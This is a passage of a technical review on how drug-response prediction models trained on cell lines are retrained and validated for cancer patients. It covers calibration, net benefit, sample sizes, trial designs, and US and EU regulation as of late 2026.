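The gap between 0.55 and 0.79 therefore isn't a reliable measure of how much retraining helps. Retraining may account for some of it, but measuring how much would require choosing the genes with one group of patients and testing the model on another. Yuan and colleagues propose using only part of the test data in step 1, to learn how few labelled patients the method needs.

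They also adjusted the cut-off for calling a patient a responder, from 0.5 to r/(r + 1), where

r = odds of response in cell lines / odds of response in patients

In the lung cancer trial of erlotinib, 28 of 370 cell lines were sensitive and 11 of 25 patients responded, so r is about 0.10 and the cut-off about 0.09. Moving the cut-off is another form of the label-shift correction, which adjusts the forecasts instead. Using a known response rate this way is legitimate, but Yuan and colleagues took the rate from the test set.

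LogitDA correctly classified 86% of xenografts treated with erlotinib and 88% of those treated with paclitaxel, but it did so by labelling every xenograft resistant. It therefore missed all three responders to erlotinib and all five to paclitaxel.

### Models trained only on patients

For three drugs, networks that Shen and colleagues trained on TCGA patients outperformed models trained on cell lines. Other teams have pooled TCGA data across drugs and cancer types to get more training data. In *Gene expression based inference of cancer drug sensitivity* (2022), Chawla, Rockstroh and colleagues assembled 3,108 records from 1,443 patients, covering 139 drugs and 29 cancer types. They held back a tenth of the records for testing, with no patient in both the training and test sets.

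Software then trained 34 models and picked the best, a collection of randomised decision trees. The best neural network ranked 19th, which Chawla and colleagues attribute to the shortage of patients. Their cell-line model, which had about 80,000 training examples, was a neural network.

The winning model had a precision-recall area of 0.85. Precision is the share of predicted responders who respond, and recall is the share of all responders that the model finds. The area summarises precision over every possible cut-off. A model that guesses scores the overall response rate on this measure, rather than the 0.5 it would score on ROC AUC. In the nine-drug TCGA test of aligned models, the response rate was about 67%. Of the 49 breast cancer records that Chawla and colleagues examined, 42 came from responders, so guessing would score about 0.86 on them. A score of 0.85 over all the cancers is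 probably better than guessing, but by less than it seems.

Adding cancer stage to the model lowered the score to 0.79. Chawla and colleagues took this as a sign that staging is not objective enough. Chance is at least as good an explanation, since the test set had only about 300 records.

Cui, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Essentiality-driven prediction of anticancer drug responses in preclinical and clinical contexts*, trained a random forest on similar TCGA data. Its inputs included estimates of how much each tumour depends on particular genes to survive. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.825. They report that it beat the earlier model on the same test set, although the earlier model had scored 0.85 in its own paper. Scores evidently vary by several hundredths between samples of TCGA patients.

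Both teams also found that patients with favourable predictions lived longer. In Cui and colleagues' analysis, a higher predicted chance of response was associated with a much lower risk of death after adjustment for cancer type, age, sex and stage (hazard ratio 0.20, 95% interval 0.08 to 0.50). Training on patients removes the mismatch with cell lines, but without a comparison treatment, the link between prediction and survival may still be purely prognostic. Cui and colleagues note the small samples and mixed treatments in TCGA and call for prospective tests.

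### Xenografts as a closer source

Another way to reduce the amount of patient data needed is to train the model first on xenografts, human tumours grown in mice, which are more like patients than cell lines are. A xenograft has a blood supply, and the mouse's liver can activate drugs like cyclophosphamide before they reach the tumour. But mouse tissue gradually replaces the tumour's human supporting tissue, and the mice lack a working immune system.

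In December 2026, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced results from its archive of more than 2,100 tumour models, grown from the tissue of nearly 1,200 patients. Newsroom America's *NIH Patient-Derived Cancer Models Mirror Human Trial Drug Response Rates* (2026) reports that researchers treated 71 randomly chosen xenografts of eight cancer types, each with one of seven drugs. The drugs had well-documented response rates from phase II trials, which are mid-sized tests of whether a drug works. Overall, the xenografts responded at rates similar to those of patients in the trials.

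This is good evidence that xenografts avoid a large label shift. A model trained on them should need a smaller intercept correction than one trained on cell lines, where the share of responders depends on an arbitrary cut-off. The evidence is less precise for any one drug, because there are only about ten of the 71 xenografts per drug. If three of ten respond, the 95% confidence interval for the response rate runs from 11% to 60%.

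Matching response rates don't show that a xenograft predicts how the patient it came from will respond. Suppose 30 of 100 patients respond to a drug, and so do 30 of their 100 xenografts. The rates could match even if the two results were unrelated. In that case, on average, only nine of the 30 patients who responded would have a xenograft that also responded, and the other 21 would have one that resisted the drug. Testing whether xenografts predict patients' responses would take a study that gives patients and their own xenografts the same drug and compares the results pair by pair.

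Xenografts are therefore a better source domain than cell lines, but they don't replace patient data. They could be most useful as an intermediate step, with a model trained first on thousands of cell-line results, then on hundreds of xenografts, then on the available patients. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) use organoids in a similar role in *PharmaFormer predicts clinical drug responses through transfer learning*.

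### Practical objections

For most drugs, existing datasets have too few patients for retraining. TCGA has about 24 patients per drug, too few to estimate even an intercept well. Wang and colleagues, the TRACER team, noted in October 2026 that patient datasets still have incomplete treatment records and inconsistent definitions of success.

Even when patient data are scarce, models should still be retrained, if only lightly. If there are too few patients to recalibrate a model, there are also too few to check its forecasts. Hospitals treat far more people than research archives contain, but most models need a profile of thousands of genes, which hospitals seldom measure. DruID, the model described in *A multi task domain adapted model to predict chemotherapy response*, needs only the mutations that a standard clinical test finds in about 300 genes. The paper reports that existing models did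 as well with this smaller test as with sequences of all the protein-coding genes, and that DruID gave robust results on two real-world clinical datasets. Models of this kind could learn from patients whom hospitals have already tested and treated.

Retraining on so few patients can overfit. In the metaDRP experiments on cell lines, adapting the model to one labelled example made its predictions worse than leaving it unchanged, and adaptation helped only with more examples. The fewer the patients, the less of the model should change. With 40 patients, it is reasonable to refit the intercept, but refitting the weights for 50 genes requires a strong penalty that keeps them near their old values. Cross-validation among the patients can set the strength of the penalty. If the data don't support a change, it will tend to select a penalty strong enough to leave the old model almost unchanged. Patients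 used for retraining or cross-validation can't also be used for the final test, for the reason LogitDA illustrates.

The most serious objection to using a retrained model to choose between drugs is that doctors chose the treatments in the patient records. Suppose drugs A and B each work in 60% of fit patients and 30% of frail ones. Doctors think drug A is harsher, so 80% of the patients who get it are fit, compared with 20% of those who get drug B. The response rate is then 54% for drug A and 36% for drug B, although the drugs work equally well. A model trained on these records would recommend drug A to everyone.

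Recording each patient's fitness and including it in the model would solve the problem in this example, but doctors also act on many things that are never entered in a dataset. A model retrained on ordinary hospital records can accurately forecast how patients will do on the drug they would have received anyway. A model used to choose between drugs should be retrained on patients from a randomised trial.

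A model retrained at one hospital is fitted to that hospital's patients and may need correcting again elsewhere. In the MD Anderson team's Hodgkin lymphoma data, treatment succeeded for 82% of patients in Vancouver and 33% in Nebraska, so a model with its intercept fitted in Vancouver would have greatly overestimated the success rate in Nebraska.

Instead of each retraining the full model, hospitals can often pool their patients to estimate the weights, which need the most data, and then each estimate their own intercept from a few dozen patients. This works if the hospitals differ mainly in their response rates. If the same reading also means different things at different hospitals, for instance because their laboratories prepare samples differently, each hospital also needs its own slope or weights. Records from several hospitals at least make such differences visible. Chawla and colleagues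 tested their patient-trained model on only three people outside TCGA, all with melanoma. It correctly identified two as responders and one as a non-responder, but three patients are too few to show whether the model transfers.

Some markers transfer without any retraining. Chawla and colleagues list several that doctors already use to choose treatments, including mutations in EGFR, excess HER2, and BCR-ABL, a fusion of two genes that drives some leukaemias. Each drug acts directly on the abnormal protein. Normal stroma doesn't carry the tumour's mutation or fusion, so it can dilute the signal but can't create it. A strong effect also remains detectable in considerably distorted data, so a model for a targeted drug may rank patients well even when its forecasts are inaccurate.

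Even these markers can predict different responses in different tissues. Drugs that block mutant BRAF shrink many melanomas but few colon cancers with the same mutation, because colon cancer cells compensate by activating EGFR. Doctors therefore combine BRAF and EGFR blockers in colon cancer, and tests in patients have shown that the combination works.

Strong markers also cover only a minority of patients. Yuan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 14% of US patients with advanced or metastatic cancer were eligible for genome-targeted treatment in 2021, and about 7% benefited. Cell-line models are meant mainly for patients without strong markers, whose response depends on many weak signals that stroma and earlier treatment can easily distort.

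Better measurements may allow more of what models learn from cell lines to transfer to patients. *PERCEPTION predicts patient response* (2024) describes a model trained on cell-line screens that uses gene expression from single cells in a patient's tumour, so it can analyse cancer cells separately from the stroma. It predicted responses in two clinical trials, one in myeloma and one in breast cancer. If results like these hold up in more trials, such models will need less retraining, but measuring how much less will still require data from patients with known outcomes.

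## Testing a model on the target population before use

A retrained model can fit the patients it learned from and still fail on the next ones, so it needs a test on patients who played no part in building it. That test is slow, because someone has to collect the outcomes. Cheaper checks can expose a broken model first, and even a model with accurate forecasts may not improve anyone's treatment. A sensible order is:

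| Test | Data needed | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift detection | Patients' profiles | Whether patients' readings differ from the training data | Whether the difference does any harm |
| Positive controls | Profiles and a known marker | Gross errors, such as reversed labels | Accuracy for drugs without a strong marker |
| Label-free accuracy estimate | Profiles | Likely accuracy if readings mean the same as before | Concept shift |
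| External validation | Profiles and outcomes | Accuracy of the forecasts in those patients | Whether using the model helps |
| Silent running | New patients as they arrive | Whether the test works in daily practice | Whether using the model helps |
| Randomised trial | Patients assigned by chance | Whether using the model helps | Whether it will go on helping |

### Stating the intended use

Before testing a model, a team should write down which patients it is for, which treatment it concerns, what decision it will change, and which clinical score doctors already use. Suppose a hospital wants a model for women with breast cancer who are due to receive a particular drug before surgery. About 15% of them have a pathological complete response. Doctors already estimate each woman's chance of this response from her age and the tumour's size and grade. With the model, they would give the drug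 to women whose predicted chance is at least 10% and offer the rest something else.

A team that leaves these choices open can settle them later in whatever way makes the model look good, for instance by moving the cut-off. The decision also determines what evidence the team needs. If women below 10% will get a second drug, the team must eventually show that they do better on it, and no forecast about the first drug can show that.

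### Tests without outcomes

One way to look for distribution shift is to train a classifier to distinguish source samples from target samples and test it on held-out samples. A ROC AUC near 0.5 means it can't separate them. This test is useful for comparing the patients who supplied the retraining data with those at a new hospital, but rarely informative for comparing cell lines with patients, which nearly always differ. If the classifier separates the two patient groups mainly by fibroblast genes, the new biopsies probably contain more stroma. If the expression of nearly every gene has shifted by a similar amount, a difference in laboratory processing is a likelier cause.

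Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference directly. It needs a rule for how similar two samples are, such as exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between their readings. Then

MMD² = average similarity within source + average similarity within target − 2 × average similarity between them

In an example with one gene, two cell lines have readings of 0 and 1, and two patients have readings of 2 and 3. If each sample also counts as a pair with itself, the average similarity is 0.80 within each group and 0.22 between them, so MMD² is about 1.16. If the patients' readings were also 0 and 1, MMD² would be 0. To check whether a value could be due to chance, researchers shuffle the source and target labels many times and count how often the shuffled data give an MMD at least as large.

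With thousands of genes, such tests can miss a shift that affects only a few of them. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of detecting artificial shifts in several datasets. The best approach was to run the samples through an already trained classifier and compare its outputs between the two groups. For drug response, this would mean comparing the distribution of the model's predictions at the two hospitals. This comparison would largely ignore genes that the model doesn't use. Rabanser and colleagues also found that classifiers trained to separate the domains helped to describe a shift and judge whether it was harmful.

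None of these tests can establish that a model will work on the target population. Trivial differences become statistically significant in a large sample, while serious ones can go undetected in a small sample. Whatever the sample size, profiles alone can't show whether P(Y|X) has changed. If a model was adversarially aligned, a domain classifier's failure to tell the populations apart from the aligned features is not reassuring, because the model was trained to produce that failure.

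Positive controls check the model's predictions against drug responses that doctors already know. A model for trastuzumab should predict more sensitivity in breast cancers with excess HER2, and a model for an EGFR blocker should predict more in lung cancers with the relevant EGFR mutations. If the predictions are reversed, the team may have swapped the labels or misaligned the gene names, as happened at Duke. But success with a marker as strong as HER2 is little evidence that predictions for chemotherapy drugs will be accurate, and most of those drugs have no control this clear.

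Researchers can also estimate a model's accuracy in patients without knowing their outcomes, but only by making a strong assumption. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed one such method, Average Thresholded Confidence, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 held-out cell lines correctly. The method finds the confidence level that 80 of the 100 predictions exceed, say 0.65. If the model's confidence exceeds 0.65 for only 60 of 100 patients, the method estimates its accuracy in patients at 60%. On standard machine-learning benchmarks, mostly image collections, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

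The method assumes that a given level of confidence goes with the same error rate in both domains. This assumption fails in the stroma example. A model that labels every patient with a high reading a responder is right about 80% of patients if the high readings come from cancer cells, but only 62% if three quarters of those readings come from stroma. The patients' profiles are the same in both cases, so the method must give the same estimate for both. So must any other method that uses only unlabelled patients, such as measuring how often separately trained models disagree.

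Accuracy is also a poor target for the breast cancer model, because labelling every woman a non-responder would be right 85% of the time. A low estimate is a good reason to stop and investigate, but the next test is still necessary after a high one.

### External validation of a locked model

The team has to fix the formula, the cut-off, how the laboratory prepares samples, how software rescales the readings, and what happens when a reading is missing. The rescaling has to stay the same, so the team can't rerun ComBat, a batch-correction method, on each new group of patients.

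After the Duke affair, the Institute of Medicine made locking a central recommendation of its 2012 report. The report advised developers to confirm a locked test on independent samples, preferably without access to the outcomes, and to release their data and code. It also recommended that, before a test is used to guide treatment in a trial, a certified laboratory run it and the developers consult the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

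The team should report the ROC AUC and at least two measures of calibration. The O/E ratio is the observed number of responders divided by the expected number, which is the sum of the forecasts. Two other measures come from fitting the recalibration formula, logit p = a + b × (old score), this time to measure the model rather than change it. The calibration slope is b, and the calibration intercept is a when b is fixed at 1. The O/E ratio and the slope should be 1, and the intercept should be 0.

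In the stroma example, the cell-line model predicts that 44% of patients will respond and 26% do, so O/E is 0.59. Correcting the intercept raises O/E to 1 but leaves the slope at 0.28, so the forecasts are still much too extreme. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, regard O/E and the slope together as a bare minimum. They also recommend plotting observed against predicted risk, because both numbers can be 1 even when the forecasts are wrong over part of the risk range.

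The model must also add predictive information to the clinical score. A fair test compares the score alone with a combination of score and model, fixed before the test, in the same patients. The combination needs its own check because, in the 2013 black-box test, the company's preset weights made the breast cancer predictions worse.

### Net benefit

Net benefit measures whether acting on the forecasts would do more good than harm. With n patients and a cut-off of t, it is

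net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

Here TP (true positives) is the number of responders the model would treat, and FP (false positives) is the number of non-responders it would treat. The cut-off sets the exchange rate. A doctor who would give the drug at a 10% chance of response, but not below, accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each successful one, so each false positive costs a ninth of a true positive. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0. Treating everyone has a net benefit of

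φ − (1 − φ) × t/(1 − t)

where φ is the response rate.

The next table applies this to a perfectly calibrated model with a ROC AUC of 0.65, used on 1,000 women of whom 150 would respond. It assumes that the model's scores, on the logit scale, follow bell curves of equal width in responders and non-responders.

| Cut-off | Responders treated | Non-responders treated | Net benefit per 1,000, model | Net benefit per 1,000, treat everyone |
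|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 130 | 610 | 62 | 56 |
| 20% | 54 | 154 | 15 | −62 |

At the 10% cut-off, using the model spares 240 women a drug that wouldn't have worked, but 20 who would have responded don't get it. This cut-off counts nine unnecessary treatments as equal to one missed responder, so sparing those 240 women offsets missing about 27 responders. The net gain over treating everyone is therefore only about 7 responders per 1,000 women. At the 20% cut-off, treating everyone does more harm than good, and the model's net gain over treating nobody is 15 per 1,000. If the clinical score already provides most of this benefit, the gene test may not be worth its cost.

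A model can also have a high odds ratio but a lower net benefit than treating everyone. Ordinary LASSO's cisplatin predictions had an odds ratio of 10.5, but following them has a higher net benefit than treating everyone only if doctors would withhold the drug from a patient with a 72% chance of response.

The formula counts every treated responder as a success for the drug. When the choice is between two drugs, however, a patient who would have responded to either gains nothing from the model. The calculation then needs to use the difference in outcome between the drugs, estimated from a randomised trial.

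### Results by hospital and subgroup

An average over several hospitals can hide large differences between them. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. Among patients with an ovarian tumour, 26% of those at specialist oncology centres had cancer, compared with 10% of those at other centres. ROC AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the specialist centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others.

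A model that predicted deaths from Covid-19 varied much more. Its average O/E ratio across 24 groups of patients was 0.65, meaning that it predicted too many deaths. In a new group, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital could not have known whether to adjust the forecasts up or down.

Testing within subgroups can also show that a model succeeds for the wrong reason. Van Calster and colleagues cite a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with a ROC AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight, pain and history of falls, and to 0.52 when they also matched details of the hospital's process, including the scanner and the urgency of the request. For a drug-response model, the equivalent check is to compare patients with the same type of cancer.

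### How many patients a test needs

The standard error of the logarithm of O/E is approximately

SE(ln O/E) = √((1 − φ)/(nφ))

To pin down a true ratio of 1 to between 0.8 and 1.25, 1.96 standard errors must equal ln 1.25, which is 0.223, so the standard error must be 0.114. With φ = 0.15,

n = 0.85 / (0.15 × 0.114²) ≈ 440

of whom about 66 would respond. Riley and colleagues give similar formulas for the ROC AUC and the slope. For a well-calibrated model with a ROC AUC of 0.65 and a 15% response rate, they imply these 95% intervals:

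| Patients | O/E | ROC AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 to 1.59 | 0.50 to 0.80 | −0.05 to 2.05 |
| 440 | 0.80 to 1.25 | 0.58 to 0.72 | 0.50 to 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 to 1.16 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.67 to 1.33 |
| 5,000 | 0.94 to 1.07 | 0.63 to 0.67 | 0.85 to 1.15 |

The slope column is only a rough guide because it again assumes bell curves of equal width, which Riley and colleagues warn is often unrealistic. The slope is so uncertain because a weak model's forecasts lie close together, which leaves little range for measuring it. For a deep vein thrombosis model with widely spread forecasts, Riley and colleagues calculated that 2,407 patients would narrow the slope's range of uncertainty to between 0.9 and 1.1. The breast cancer model would need about 11,000 patients for the same precision.

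A common rule of thumb is to test a model on at least 100 patients who had the event it predicts, and ideally 200 or more (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015, *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*). If the event is response to treatment and 15% of patients respond, that means about 670 patients in total, and ideally 1,330 or more. But the right number depends on the model. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) calculated sample sizes for testing a Covid-19 model of an outcome that affected 43% of patients. Estimating the ROC AUC precisely enough would need 347 patients, while the calibration slope would need 949, including 408 with the event.

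One simulation ran 100 validation studies, each with 100 patients, of a model assumed to be perfectly calibrated. Where the model predicted a 90% risk, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% between studies. A small study can therefore make a good model look bad, or the reverse.

Drug-response research rarely reaches these numbers. The largest of the four trials that Geeleher and colleagues used had 168 patients. Neighbouring fields have the same problem. *Prediction models for immune checkpoint inhibitor-related cardiovascular toxicity*, a review of models that predict heart damage from cancer immunotherapy, found that only seven models had been externally validated, mostly in small samples, and that several models had not been checked for calibration.

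A hospital that treats 80 eligible women a year would need five and a half years to reach 440. Six such hospitals could do it in one year, and would learn how much the results differ between them. If 30% of the women end up without a usable sample or outcome, as S1314's investigators advise others to expect, the team needs to enrol about 630 to be left with 440.

### Dividing a small group of patients

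A retrained model has to be tested on patients whose data weren't used to retrain it. Refitting the intercept to 100 patients makes the average forecast equal the response rate in those 100, so their ratio of observed to expected responses (O/E) is exactly 1, whatever the rate is in everyone else. Refitting the slope as well makes the calibration slope in those patients exactly 1. The fitting guarantees both values, so they aren't evidence that the model works.

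Splitting 100 patients into one half for retraining and one for testing is usually a mistake. With a 15% response rate, each half would have seven or eight responders, too few for either purpose. It is better to retrain the model lightly on all 100, estimate its performance provisionally with cross-validation, and test it properly on patients who arrive later.

If a published trial gives the response rate, the team can set the model's intercept from that rate and use all 100 patients for an early test. If the model clearly fails, the team can use those patients' data to help retrain it, but it will need new patients to test the retrained version.

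With more patients, splitting them by date or hospital gives a harder test than splitting them at random, because random halves share the same laboratory, staff and years. Van Calster and colleagues recommend "internal–external" cross-validation when data come from several places. For example, a team with 100 patients at each of four hospitals trains a model on three hospitals, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this until each hospital has been the test once. It then builds the final model from all 400 patients. The four scores show how well models built this way perform at a hospital they weren't trained on. The final model still needs an external test, ideally at a fifth hospital.

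### Silent running and randomised trials

In silent running, the hospital applies the locked model to new patients during normal care, but nobody who treats them sees the forecasts. This exposes problems that don't show up in stored data, such as biopsies with too little tumour or results that arrive after treatment has begun. The laboratory can also measure some samples twice to check whether their labels agree, since 4 of 14 repeated labels in S1314 did not. Because the forecasts don't influence treatment, the team can compare them fairly with the outcomes of patients who get the drug.

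Silent running can't show whether doctors would make better decisions with the model, since they might ignore it or follow it when they shouldn't. Testing this requires a randomised trial. One design randomly assigns patients to care with or without the model. This measures the effect of the model as doctors use it, but most patients may get the same treatment either way. If the model changes treatment for a quarter of patients and raises their response rate by 20 percentage points, the two groups differ by only 5 points overall. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 times as many patients as detecting a 20-point one.

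A more efficient design is to test everyone but randomise only the patients for whom the model and usual care disagree. It needs about a sixteenth as many randomised patients, though the team must test four people for each one it randomises. If the purpose is to choose between two drugs, the team can instead randomise all patients between the drugs and test for a treatment interaction. This also shows how each drug performs in patients for whom the model would have advised against it.

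### Whether any model is ever validated

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. They agree that success at dozens of hospitals would be reassuring, but it would not guarantee success at the next one. They reject the common practice of declaring a model valid once its ROC AUC passes 0.7 or 0.8. They also question journals that require every new model to come with one external validation, since this tempts teams to report a single favourable setting.

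A model's predictions can become less accurate over time, as happened with EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its ROC AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so a hospital that monitored only the ranking would have missed the growing overestimate.

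A model trained on noisy measurements can make worse forecasts after a hospital adopts a more precise instrument, because it learned to give those measurements less weight than precise ones deserve. A laboratory that moves from microarrays to RNA sequencing should therefore test the model again.

The argument is convincing for calibration, where drift is common and large. It is hard to apply to rare cancers, though, because a hospital may never see 440 suitable patients. A reasonable compromise is to use evidence from other hospitals to reduce what each one has to check. If the calibration slope has been similar at ten hospitals, an eleventh can concentrate on its own observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* points out that the word "validated" can sound like approval for clinical use, so it is still best avoided.

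Monitoring becomes harder once doctors act on the forecasts. If doctors prevent a complication that a model predicted, the forecast looks wrong. With a drug-response model, if women with a predicted chance of response below 10% no longer get the drug, nobody learns whether they would have responded. The hospital can then check calibration only among the women it treats, and the ROC AUC will usually fall because their forecasts are more alike. Continuing to randomise some patients near the cut-off would supply some of the missing data, if the treatments are close enough in value for this to be ethical.

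Problems also take longer to detect when patient numbers are small. If a hospital treats 200 patients a year and 30 respond, as the model predicted, the 95% confidence interval for that year's ratio of observed to expected responses (O/E) runs from about 0.72 to 1.39. Pooling results with other hospitals helps to detect a change that affects them all, such as a new standard treatment, but not a fault in one laboratory.

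### Reporting standards

*TRIPOD+AI*, an international guideline that Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) published in the BMJ, lists what a paper should report when it develops or evaluates a prediction model. Complete reporting lets outsiders see, for example, how a team chose its patients and handled missing data, but it doesn't ensure that the model is good. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) gives a way to score how completely a paper complies.

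*PROBAST+AI*, from Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), helps readers judge the quality of a study. It has 16 questions about how a team developed a model and 18 about how the team evaluated it, according to a guide by Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026). The questions cover the patients and data sources, the measurements, the outcome and the analysis. Users also rate whether the study applies to their own patients. A cell-line model would rate poorly on applicability, even if it scored very well on other cell lines, because its data source and outcome differ from those in the clinic.

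Neither guideline is law, and neither sets a minimum ROC AUC or calibration slope.

### US and EU rules in late 2026

In the United States, the rules depend partly on who runs the test. Many gene-expression tests are laboratory developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have explicitly treated them as medical devices. A federal court struck down the rule in March 2025, and the FDA restored the regulation's earlier wording that September, according to its *Laboratory Developed Tests* page.

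These laboratories must still follow the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the federal law on laboratory quality. CLIA requires a laboratory to measure accurately and reliably, but it doesn't require proof that the result predicts a patient's response or improves treatment. A laboratory could therefore comply with CLIA and still offer a cell-line model that had never passed external validation.

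The CLIA rules, which govern US clinical laboratories, may change. In July 2026 two federal health agencies asked for comments on updating them, including how laboratories should validate their own tests, as Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* reports. The request also covered AI. It did not itself change any requirement, and comments closed on 14 September, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *The Future of Lab Compliance*. ADLM (2026), a professional body for laboratory medicine, replied that AI tools should meet the same standards of validation and monitoring as other laboratory tests.

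Companies that sell a model as a medical device deal with the FDA directly. The agency's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI devices from development to use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, the FDA expects developers to test performance in representative populations and watch for drift after release.

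Under final FDA guidance from August 2025, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes, including retraining, along with the device and then make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Such a plan could suit a model whose intercept needs regular updating, provided the plan also specifies how the company will test each update.

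In the European Union, laboratory tests already need evidence that the marker is related to the condition, that the laboratory can measure it accurately, and that the result is informative in the intended patients. The AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" systems, including suitable test data, human oversight and monitoring after sale. These rules cover AI-enabled medical devices and laboratory tests that need an outside assessment before sale (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*). The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) lobbied unsuccessfully for a single set of rules under the existing device laws.

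*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the AI Act to delay the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The European Commission may also limit duties that duplicate equally protective rules in device law. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.
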